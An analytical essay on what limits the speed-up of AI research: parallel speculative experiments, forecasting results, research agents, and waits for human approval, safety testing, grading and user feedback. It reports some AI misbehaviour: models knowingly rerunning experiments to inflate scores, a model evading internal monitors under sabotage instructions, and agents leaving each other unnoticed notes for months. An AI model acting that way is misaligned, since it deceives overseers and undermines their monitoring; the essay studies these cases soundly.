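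A laboratory would probably need both kinds. Suppose an idea goes through ten one-day tests in a row and then a ten-day test at larger scale. Making the small tests 35 times shorter cuts the total from 20 days to 10.3, so the idea gets through testing less than twice as fast. The laboratory could combine twenty promising ideas in one ten-day test, and if they all worked, it would have twenty improvements after that one test. But if the combined model did worse than expected, the laboratory would have to find out which of the twenty caused the problem, and that could take several more large tests.

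## Running alternatives in parallel instead of waiting

A laboratory that can't shorten its experiments may still be able to run fewer of them in a row. One way is to speculate, which means starting the follow-up experiments for each possible result before the result is known. Suppose a one-week test will show whether a new optimizer beats the old one. If it does, the researcher will try it on a larger model, and if it doesn't, they will try a different optimizer. Running all three tests in the first week saves a week, but one of the three turns out to be useless.

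The waste grows quickly over a longer chain. Suppose a researcher plans ten yes-or-no experiments, and the design of each depends on all the earlier answers. The second experiment has two possible versions, the third has four, and the tenth has 512. Running every version at once takes one round instead of ten, but it needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 runs, of which only ten matter.

Looking only part of the way ahead is far cheaper.

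| Steps covered per round | Runs at once | Rounds | Total runs | Speedup | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speculation) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 31 | 2 | 62 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 10 | 102 |

The first doubling of speed requires only 50% more compute, but the last, from two rounds to one, multiplies the compute by more than 16.

Finding the highest stable learning rate among 1,024 candidates takes ten rounds if each round runs one test that halves the range. Running 31 evenly spaced tests at once leaves 32 candidates after the first round and one after the second. The parallel search is five times faster but uses about six times the compute.

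Some chains of experiments take far fewer runs to cover in parallel. If each experiment has two possible outcomes and depends only on the result just before it, it has at most two versions, so 19 runs cover every case of a ten-experiment chain in one round. But researchers usually keep each change that works and test the next one on top of it, so the versions multiply. They multiply faster when an experiment has more than two possible outcomes. With ten, covering two steps at once takes 11 runs, compared with two runs if the second step waits for the first.

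A researcher also has to know in advance what each answer would call for. Faster and more numerous AI researchers would help here, because they could write the code for hundreds of branches while a person was still writing the first. They couldn't plan for a result that nobody had imagined, though, and no laboratory could simply run everything. Trammell points out that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. (A laboratory could also run only the branch it expects, which is cheap if its predictions are good.)

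### How many rounds the usual search methods leave

Researchers have used parallel search for years to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that are fixed before training. The simplest methods are grid search, which tries every combination of a few values, and random search, which draws combinations at random. Both can do all their runs at the same time. If 5 percent of combinations are good enough, trying them at random one at a time takes 20 runs on average. Running 59 at once gives a 95 percent chance of including a good one, so the search is 20 times faster for about three times the compute.

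Successive halving saves compute by stopping poor runs early. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with nine models. All nine train for one unit of time, the best three continue to a total of three units, and the best one continues to a total of nine. If each model resumes where it stopped, nine machines finish the search in the time of one full run.

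The rounds can still cause waiting, because a machine that finishes early sits idle until the slowest model in its round is done, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The asynchronous version, ASHA, removes this wait by promoting a model as soon as it ranks near the top of those that have finished. It promotes some models by mistake, roughly 30 in a first round of 1,000. Li and colleagues tested ASHA on two image-recognition tasks with 25 machines instead of one. The time to find good settings fell from nearly 400 minutes to about 40 on one task, and from about 700 minutes to under 25 on the other, where good settings were harder to find. With 500 machines, ASHA found good settings for a language model in about the time one full training run takes.

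Population-based training fits the rounds of tuning inside a single training run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many models at once with different settings. At intervals, a model that was doing badly copied the parameters and settings of a better one, then changed the settings slightly. The settings improve during training, so the search takes no longer than one run. But copying favours settings that help soonest. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that a good schedule often keeps the learning rate high for much of the run, while population-based training tends to lower it too early. In its basic form, the method also can't compare architectures, because parameters from one don't fit another.

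Bayesian optimization depends more on earlier results, because it fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses that model to choose the next settings. The batch version chooses several settings at a time, often by filling in a made-up result for each unfinished run so that it doesn't choose the same settings again. A hundred trials in batches of ten still take as long as ten full runs in a row. Li and colleagues expect the parallel version to do worse than the sequential one, because it makes each choice with less information.

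*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, which keeps a database of programs scored by an automatic test. A language model changes the better programs, and the system adds the results and their scores to the database. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method used since 1969. The program behind its matrix results came from a line of 15 changes, each tested before the next. Fifteen such tests would take two and a half hours at ten minutes each, or 15 weeks if each were a one-week training run, however many other lines the system explored in parallel.

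Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per test, but that slow tests limit how many changes can build on one another unless many machines share each test. A training run is much harder to divide among machines than a test that consists of many separate attempts at a search problem.

| Method | Rounds that remain | Shortest time with plenty of chips |
|---|---|---|
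| Grid or random search | 1 | one full run |
| Successive halving | usually 3 to 5, mostly short | about one full run, plus waits for slow models |
| ASHA | the same stages, without the shared waits | about one full run |
| Population-based training | many, inside the run | one full run |
| Batch Bayesian optimization | number of trials ÷ batch size | that many full runs |
| Evolutionary search | at least the longest line of useful changes | that many tests |

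Evolutionary systems can also speculate. *FlashEvolve* (2026) describes a system that starts some stages of the search before earlier ones have finished. The system produced new proposals 3.5 times as fast as a version that completed each stage in turn. Some of its work is out of date by the time it is ready, so the system has to update, repair or discard it.

### The loss from choosing trials before seeing results

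Anyone who starts many trials at once can't use the result of the first to choose the second. Statisticians measure the resulting loss with the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player divides T pulls among K machines with unknown average payouts. The loss, called regret, is the difference between the player's expected total winnings and the expected total from using the best machine for every pull.

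Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, study a player who must choose the pulls in M batches and sees the results only at the end of each. Clinical trials often work this way, with doctors treating one group of patients before they design the next trial. The best strategy's worst-case regret grows roughly as:

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table leaves out K, constants and logarithmic factors, and takes T to be a million.

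| Batches | Power of T | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| A million (one pull each) | 1/2 | 1,000 |

With a single batch, the player learns which machine is best only when there are no pulls left. A second batch removes 99 percent of the regret, and batches after the fifth reduce it little further. The strategy that achieves this is much like successive halving. It tries every remaining machine equally often, drops the clearly worse ones at the end of each batch, and uses the last batch on the best survivor.

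These figures are for the worst case, where the best machine is only slightly better than the others. If the margin is clear, a player who sees every result can do much better than the last row. Matching that performance may take a number of batches proportional to the logarithm of T, which is only about 14 for a million pulls.

The result is encouraging for parallel research, but it applies only when the player knows all the options at the start. Gao and colleagues' player never discovers a new machine by pulling an old one, whereas researchers often get new ideas from testing old ones, as when training networks with dozens of layers revealed the problem that led to residual connections. So a laboratory can choose in a few rounds among ideas it already has, but the theory doesn't show how many rounds it takes to reach ideas that come from earlier results. Regret also counts every poor trial,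 while a laboratory may care only about the best model it ends up with.

### Parallel search by research agents

Some recent experiments have directly measured the trade-off between compute and time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on one mathematical problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 threads beat the best published result much sooner but used more compute in total. The threads shared their best finds but worked partly independently.

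SkyPilot, a project that makes software for running jobs on several clouds, gave an AI agent 16 GPUs and a script for training a small language model, with five minutes for each run. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, mostly in waves of 10 to 13. One wave tested six model widths at once and produced the biggest improvement in the model's design. SkyPilot estimates that a single GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss. Sixteen GPUs for eight hours come to 128 GPU-hours, so the parallel search was nine times faster but used about 1.8 times the compute.

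That estimate probably overstates the advantage of the parallel search. The 72 hours come from a simulation, and the ninefold speedup equals the ratio of experiments per hour. SkyPilot therefore seems to have assumed that an agent working one run at a time would need as many experiments. Such an agent might need fewer, because it could learn from each result before starting the next run.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) actually ran the one-GPU version. Their agents attempted 30 past data-science competitions, and the score is the average share of human entrants they beat.

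| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| 8 GPUs, no shared results | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| 8 GPUs, shared results | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Eight GPUs running for three hours use as much compute as one GPU running for 24 hours, and agents that shared results across the eight GPUs scored slightly higher. In this case, the laboratory would get an eightfold speedup without using more compute. When agents didn't share results, the eight-GPU run started well but levelled off close to the single GPU's final score, because every attempt began from scratch. The agents therefore needed successive rounds of building on one another's results to keep improving.

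Spreading a fixed amount of compute across more GPUs would eventually make results worse. The formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results predicts that 24 GPU-hours would give the best result on about four GPUs running for six hours. It also predicts that 24 GPUs running for one hour would do worse than one GPU running for 24 hours, though they tested no more than eight GPUs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts at a task helped only once each attempt had enough compute to make progress.

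The gains also depend on the task. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave a single agent the same total budget as four agents working in parallel. The four did better on three tasks, including a programming contest and speeding up a low-level program, but no better on the fourth, training a small language model. Even there, they presumably finished much sooner, since each had only a quarter of the budget to spend. The best results on all four tasks came from a team that worked in four rounds, sharing its work and starting each new round with only the best solution from the last.

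In these experiments, time was cheap to buy. The price was nowhere near 102 times the compute for a tenfold speedup, because each search had many promising things to try at any moment and each test was short. (How far many researchers can coordinate is a separate limit. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several teams did better than either one big team or the same number of agents working alone.)

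### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

Parallel work helps most when research needs no long experiments. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. The agents proved that the equations can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the problem as one of six then remaining from a list the Clay Mathematics Institute drew up in 2000.

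OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done as much work as a single agent could do in about 100 years.

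Some of this was speculation in this section's sense. Nobody knew whether the equations could break down, so OpenAI asked some groups to prove that they could and others to prove that they couldn't. One side was bound to fail, but neither had to wait for the other.

Some of the work was still sequential. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the same question for a fluid with no viscosity or outside force. Their success persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI gave the other agents their solution to build on. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the rest. If work on the easier problem began at the same time as work on the others, it took more than half of the 88 hours, and 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes from the start might not have finished any sooner.

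The credit is in dispute, which affects what the 88 hours measure. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about his progress with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and adopting their method. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. But OpenAI did begin after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and even a rumour can save time by suggesting that a solution is within reach.

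The case is strong evidence that very large numbers of agents can shorten a hard piece of reasoning. An agent with an idea for a proof can work through it in minutes, and often finds any flaws without an outside test. The final check took less than a day and left no doubt about the answer. So almost everything on the critical path was thinking or calculation, which AI can do quickly.

Training research lacks both advantages. A discovery that needs 20 rounds of feedback takes less than a day if each round takes an hour, but 20 weeks if each round is a one-week training run. Giving each of 10,000 agents its own test on 64 chips would require 640,000 chips, and the results would be noisy and might not hold for a larger model. The Navier–Stokes result is a better guide to the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as designing faster low-level programs, where a computer can test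 a new version in seconds or minutes.

### Buying time with compute

Speculation saves time but uses more compute, so compute becomes the constraint. The Navier–Stokes effort was expensive even without training runs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the output from all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. OpenAI also moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, so those problems had to wait.

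Speculation is least worthwhile for a laboratory whose chips are already busy. Suppose it can run 31 one-week experiments at once and has 31 equally valuable projects, each a chain of ten yes-or-no experiments. Without speculation, every project advances one step a week, and all 31 finish after ten weeks. If the laboratory instead gives all its chips to one project at a time and runs every experiment that the next five steps could require, each project takes two weeks. Four projects finish early, the fifth still finishes in week ten, and the other 26 finish late, the last of them in week 62.

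Speculation can still make sense for such a laboratory if one project is holding up everything else. Covering two steps at a time on that project would halve its ten weeks and take only two of the 31 places away from other projects during that time. Laboratories whose researchers think 50 times faster would have more reason to do this, since they would lose more potential work in each week of waiting. But those researchers would also have more ideas to test, which also takes chips.

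Running alternatives in parallel is hardest for the largest training runs. A lab that needs half its chips for a three-month run can try at most two versions at once, and only by stopping everything else.

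## Predicting results instead of running experiments

A laboratory that can predict how its experiments will turn out can avoid running most of the branches. It can use a forecast to drop an experiment, which saves the week and the chips the experiment would have needed. Or it can run the experiment and start the follow-up for the most likely result without waiting. Processors use this second approach for branches in a program. When the next instruction depends on an unfinished calculation, the processor predicts the result and carries on, then discards the extra work if the prediction was wrong.

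A laboratory that skips an experiment because it trusts its forecast may never find out that the forecast was wrong. If it runs the experiment but starts follow-up work based on the forecast before the result is in, it will find out about a wrong forecast when the run ends, having wasted some computing and saved no time.

### How many rounds a forecaster saves

Suppose a project needs n experiments of equal length, and the design of each depends on the results of those before it. A forecaster predicts each result correctly with probability p. The lab forecasts the first result and uses that forecast to design the second experiment. It repeats this until it has designed all n experiments, then starts them all at once.

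When the round ends, every experiment up to and including the first one with a wrong forecast is valid, because its design relied only on correct forecasts. The later ones followed the wrong branch, so the laboratory plans again from that point and starts another round. Each wrong forecast therefore costs one extra round, except that a wrong forecast of the last result costs nothing. The other n − 1 forecasts are each wrong with probability 1 − p, which gives:

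expected rounds = 1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)

The table shows the averages for ten experiments. The last column includes runs on branches that turned out to be wrong.

| Forecasts that are right | Rounds | Speedup | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 32.5 |
| 64% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| 77% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 5.3 | 14.5 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |

Suppose a project needs ten yes-or-no experiments, and each result determines which experiment comes next. Running every possible branch five steps at a time finishes the project in two rounds with 62 runs. Running only the experiments predicted by a forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time takes slightly less than two rounds on average, with about 15 runs.

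The formula is Amdahl's law in another form, with the error rate as the serial fraction. At 77 percent accuracy, the speedup can't exceed 1/0.23, or about 4.3 times, however long the chain is.

The calculation assumes that thinking takes no time and that the laboratory has enough chips to run the whole chain at once, which it wouldn't have for its largest training runs. It also assumes that researchers can list the possible outcomes in advance and that errors are independent. If errors come in clusters, the average number of rounds may stay the same, but some chains will finish in one round while others take nearly ten. Perhaps the most optimistic assumption is that p stays constant along the chain, since the forecaster has to predict the ninth result in the first round, before seeing the first eight.

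### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could tell which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of methods compared in the same paper, described each without its results, and counted the one that won on more benchmarks as the better idea. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it chose correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent without the training.

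They also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers spent about nine minutes each on a pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, compared with 29 for the system. Using only the answers of the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards, would have given 27 correct. The sample is too small to show convincingly that the system beats good experts, but it suggests that experts find these predictions very hard.

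A model might score well by remembering results or by using a shortcut. To prevent remembering, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and they kept later papers out of the search. To look for shortcuts, they had a language model suggest ones the system might be using, such as preferring specialised ideas. Across 289 of these, accuracy averaged 81.3 percent when the shortcut favoured the better idea and 68.5 percent when it favoured the worse one. So the system used such shortcuts to some extent but did not depend on them.

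The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 64 percent, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. A follow-up paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards. That model reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the result is weaker evidence about predicting future research.

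With these accuracies, the formula gives three to four rounds instead of ten. But labs more often test a small change to their own model than compare two published methods.

### Forecasts from a laboratory's own records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, came closer to that situation. They collected 2,653 real experiments, including changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software that runs models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would help. They scored how well the predicted order of the changes matched the true order, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. Showing Claude records of other experiments in the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from different settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

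Past results can also mislead. A simple statistical method that averaged the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a small model, because the variant had mostly helped elsewhere. But this model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly without any records of past experiments.

A forecaster can become less accurate as research moves on. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose experiments by rewarding it for the gains that a forecaster predicted. The forecaster started with 100 real results. Without new results, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72 percent to 37 percent, which is worse than chance. In another version, the researchers paused four times to run the proposals that the forecaster rated highest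 and gave it the results, and its accuracy ended at 61 percent.

Training a model to get high ratings from a forecaster is a harsh test of the forecaster, because the training pushes the model towards whatever the forecaster overrates. A laboratory that used forecasts to plan a long chain of experiments would have a milder form of the same problem, because the later experiments would be less like any on record.

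One remedy is to rely only on confident predictions. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and scores. When the model's confidence is high enough, a research agent continues from the prediction without running the program. The agent still runs any program predicted to set a new best score. On 17 data-science competitions, this cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40 percent, and the final results were about as good.

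Much of that saving may come from predicting bugs, because more than half of the programs in the training data had crashed. The model also had about half a million past runs to learn from. Its predictions matched the real output for 78 percent of new programs in competitions it had trained on, but for only 53 percent in three competitions it had not trained on.

### Forecasts from smaller and unfinished runs

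Scaling laws are the most established way to forecast the results of a large training run. OpenAI closely predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Researchers still have to wait for the smaller runs to finish, though that takes less time than the large run. The forecasts can also miss effects that appear only in large models.

Researchers can forecast the rest of a training run from the start of its learning curve, which shows the model's score as training proceeds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real runs, along with the settings and a description or code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect.

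| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, measured by loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured mostly by reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |

For smooth loss curves, forecasts that used information about the experiment were little better than simply extending the curve. This information helped more with noisy rewards, but the forecasts were still poor. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

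Knowing how training works helps most in predicting results when the important change takes effect late. Zhao and colleagues compared training runs whose code differed in a way that took effect only after the first 20 percent of training. Two language models read a description of the change and ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20 percent mark gave the correct order 46 percent of the time.

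Early curves could also reduce the time lost to wrong forecasts in a predicted chain. If the first fifth of a run always revealed a wrong forecast, each error would add a fifth of a round instead of a whole one. A chain of ten experiments, forecast with 77 percent accuracy, would then take 1.4 times as long as a single experiment, instead of 3.1 times. Real curves are less reliable, especially in reinforcement learning.

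### Research taste as a substitute for experiments

Much of research taste is the ability to predict results, and a researcher who predicts well needs fewer experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI researchers will have a limited effect until they are better than the best human researchers at predicting which experiments will work. Until then, it argues, laboratories short of compute would do better to spend it on experiments than on running AI researchers.

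*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill directly. AI models and human experts designed experiments on eight research tasks, and the same AI coder ran them one at a time on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. A factor of two means reaching the same score in half the experimental time on the same hardware, so this is evidence that taste can shorten a chain of experiments.

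Extra thinking may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, though the uncertainty range included the possibility of no gain. If the effect is real, researchers who think 50 times faster could use some of their waiting time to improve their experiments.

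These tasks had quick tests and clear scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between simply predicting the last score again and the limit that random variation places on accuracy.

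The tasks also didn't require new ideas. In a sample of 540 final submissions from the models, none had a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested invention more directly. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and asked them to invent a method for training a model after pretraining. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen SDPO.

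Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and over similar wall-clock time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models used part of their budget to rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results.

The test covers one invention and combines having ideas with choosing and running experiments, so it can't show how much of the failure came from poor taste. But the reruns were clearly a bad use of experiments. A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably learned of SDPO from its training data and began to implement it, but stopped after several negative results. Current systems seem better at choosing among known methods than at finding a new one or recognising when to persist with it.

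### The results that nobody expects

The most valuable experiments may be the ones whose results forecasters get wrong. Researchers developed residual networks, for example, after finding to their surprise that deeper networks could do worse than shallower ones even on the images they were trained on. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* similarly counts Muon as a deep contribution to the NanoGPT speedrun because it came from original research. A forecaster trained on past results would tend to underrate ideas that don't resemble past successes.

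A serious objection to dropping experiments is that forecasts will wrongly reject some good ideas. Suppose 5 of 100 ideas work, and a forecaster is right 77 percent of the time about both good and bad ideas. Testing only the ideas predicted to work cuts the number of tests from 100 to about 26, but it also loses nearly a quarter of the good ideas. If those include the most original ones, a laboratory may lose far more than a quarter of the value. It could reduce this loss by testing some of the rejected ideas.

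The objection is much weaker against carrying on while the experiment runs. The laboratory still gets the surprising result as early as it would have without a forecast, but loses the work it had started on the expected branch. The number of rounds is one plus the number of surprises, so a chain of 200 experiments with 20 surprises would take 21 rounds. A surprise that nobody had listed as possible could cause a longer delay, because researchers might need several further experiments to understand it.

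Forecasting still saves time if surprises are common, as they may be, since researchers seldom run an experiment when they are sure of the answer. Suppose that in a chain of ten experiments, five of the nine forecasts that matter are certain to be right and four have an even chance. Running the whole predicted chain takes three rounds on average. If the laboratory skips the five experiments whose results are certain, the remaining five also take three rounds on average and use fewer chips. Its forecasts for the experiments it still runs would then be no better than chance, even though forecasting had cut the project from ten rounds to three.

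## Human approval, safety testing, data labelling and feedback from users

Good forecasts can spare a laboratory some experiments, but researchers must also wait for people. An agent may stop to ask a researcher a question, a finished model may need safety tests, training may need tasks and grades from experts, and some faults appear only after customers have used a model for weeks. Faster AI researchers don't speed up any of these people. Some of these waits are gates, or checks that work must pass before it can continue. People can choose to remove a gate, unlike the updates that a training run requires.

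### Decisions and corrections by researchers

When an agent needs a decision from a person, any work that depends on the answer has to wait. OpenAI's agents needed a person's help in over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI has not published how long they waited each time, but even a short wait can greatly reduce a fast agent's speedup. For example, an agent working at 50 times human speed could finish a six-hour task in about seven minutes. If it has to ask one question and the researcher takes 20 minutes to answer, the task takes 27 minutes and the speedup falls from 50 to 13.

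Much of this waiting can overlap with other work. The agent can turn to another part of the task, or assume the likeliest answer and redo the work if it guessed wrong. A researcher can also run several agents, so that some work while others wait, but one person can answer only so many questions. If each answer takes five minutes, a researcher can give 96 in an eight-hour day. A single agent that finishes a task every seven minutes and asks one question per task would need 67, so 96 answers would be too few for two such agents.

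A laboratory can also set a time limit on a decision and choose in advance what happens when the time runs out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's monitoring system, which looks for agents that steal data, break into systems or try to defeat safeguards. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

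Under this rule, the work continues while people investigate, so a false alarm need not cause any delay. But an agent working at 50 times human speed could do 50 hours of work in the hour before the pause. Faster agents therefore make a human check less protective, and waiting for one also holds up more work.

### Safety tests before release and internal use

A release often waits for safety tests, some of them run by outsiders. The table gives some of the durations from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them from developers' and testers' reports with help from an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

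| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) likewise reports that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. Many developers don't publish how long testers had access, so these cases may not be typical.

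The figures measure the time testers got, which may be less than they needed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take significant time.

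Testing can overlap with the last stages of training. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release and reported preliminary results six days before it. For GPT-4o, outside testers started on unfinished versions about ten weeks before the launch in May 2024 and continued for about six weeks after it. But testing of the final version has to wait until that version exists. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If a test finds a fault, developers have to fix it before the next test can start, as in debugging.

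Government review can further delay a model's release. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system that gives the government early access to the most capable models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access in their release schedules. This period comes before a company shares the model with trusted partners, and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the public usually gets a model even later.

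None of this has to delay the research loop, because a laboratory can use a model internally before releasing it. Checks before internal use are newer and appear to be shorter. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, but gives no duration.

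Suppose a laboratory takes 90 days to make a model, and faster researchers cut that to nine. If the laboratory's own staff can use the model after a 24-hour review, they get it after 10 days instead of 91, about nine times as fast. If the public has to wait for three weeks of outside tests, it gets the model after 30 days instead of 111, less than four times as fast. So as long as the internal review stays short, testing before public release would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a company, though it would leave the public further behind.

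### Expert labels and automatic grading

Reinforcement learning on a task can't start until somebody has written the task and a way to grade the answers. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, as saying that each one takes an engineer about a week and targets a single failure observed in a leading model. Hundreds of engineers can write tasks in parallel while another model trains, so the week need not lengthen the critical path. But they can't design a task around a failure until a model has shown it, so each new model may require another round of task writing.

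The people who provide this data have become harder to replace. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that data companies such as Scale AI have moved from large crowds of workers to qualified experts, and that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

AI and automatic checks have replaced people most fully where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof in Lean or a program that must pass a set of tests. AI also helps judge how models behave. To compare Astra with an older model, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often each model was flagged for more serious misaligned behaviour. A person spending ten minutes reading each task would need 9,000 hours, or more than four working years.

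Fast grading is less useful when the grades are wrong. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions an automatic grader accepted. A model trained on such grades could learn to pass the grader without learning to write code that maintainers would accept. Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

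People still have to check the graders, but they can check a sample of the grades while training continues. The delay becomes serious when they find that a grader has been rewarding the wrong thing, because the laboratory may then have to repeat part of the run.

### Feedback from users

Some feedback arrives within seconds, such as when a user rejects an answer. Other outcomes take time to observe. A laboratory that wants to know whether customers are still using a model after 30 days has to wait 30 days. Having more customers makes the result more precise but does not shorten the wait.

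Developers may wait for such feedback before widening access. OpenAI first gave Astra to a small group that included the US government and selected companies, and planned to give defenders wider access to the model's hacking abilities after seeing how it performed (Fortune, 2026). Problems can also go unnoticed for months. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board for that long before staff learned of it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Better monitoring could have shortened that delay, though not the time needed for a 30-day measurement.

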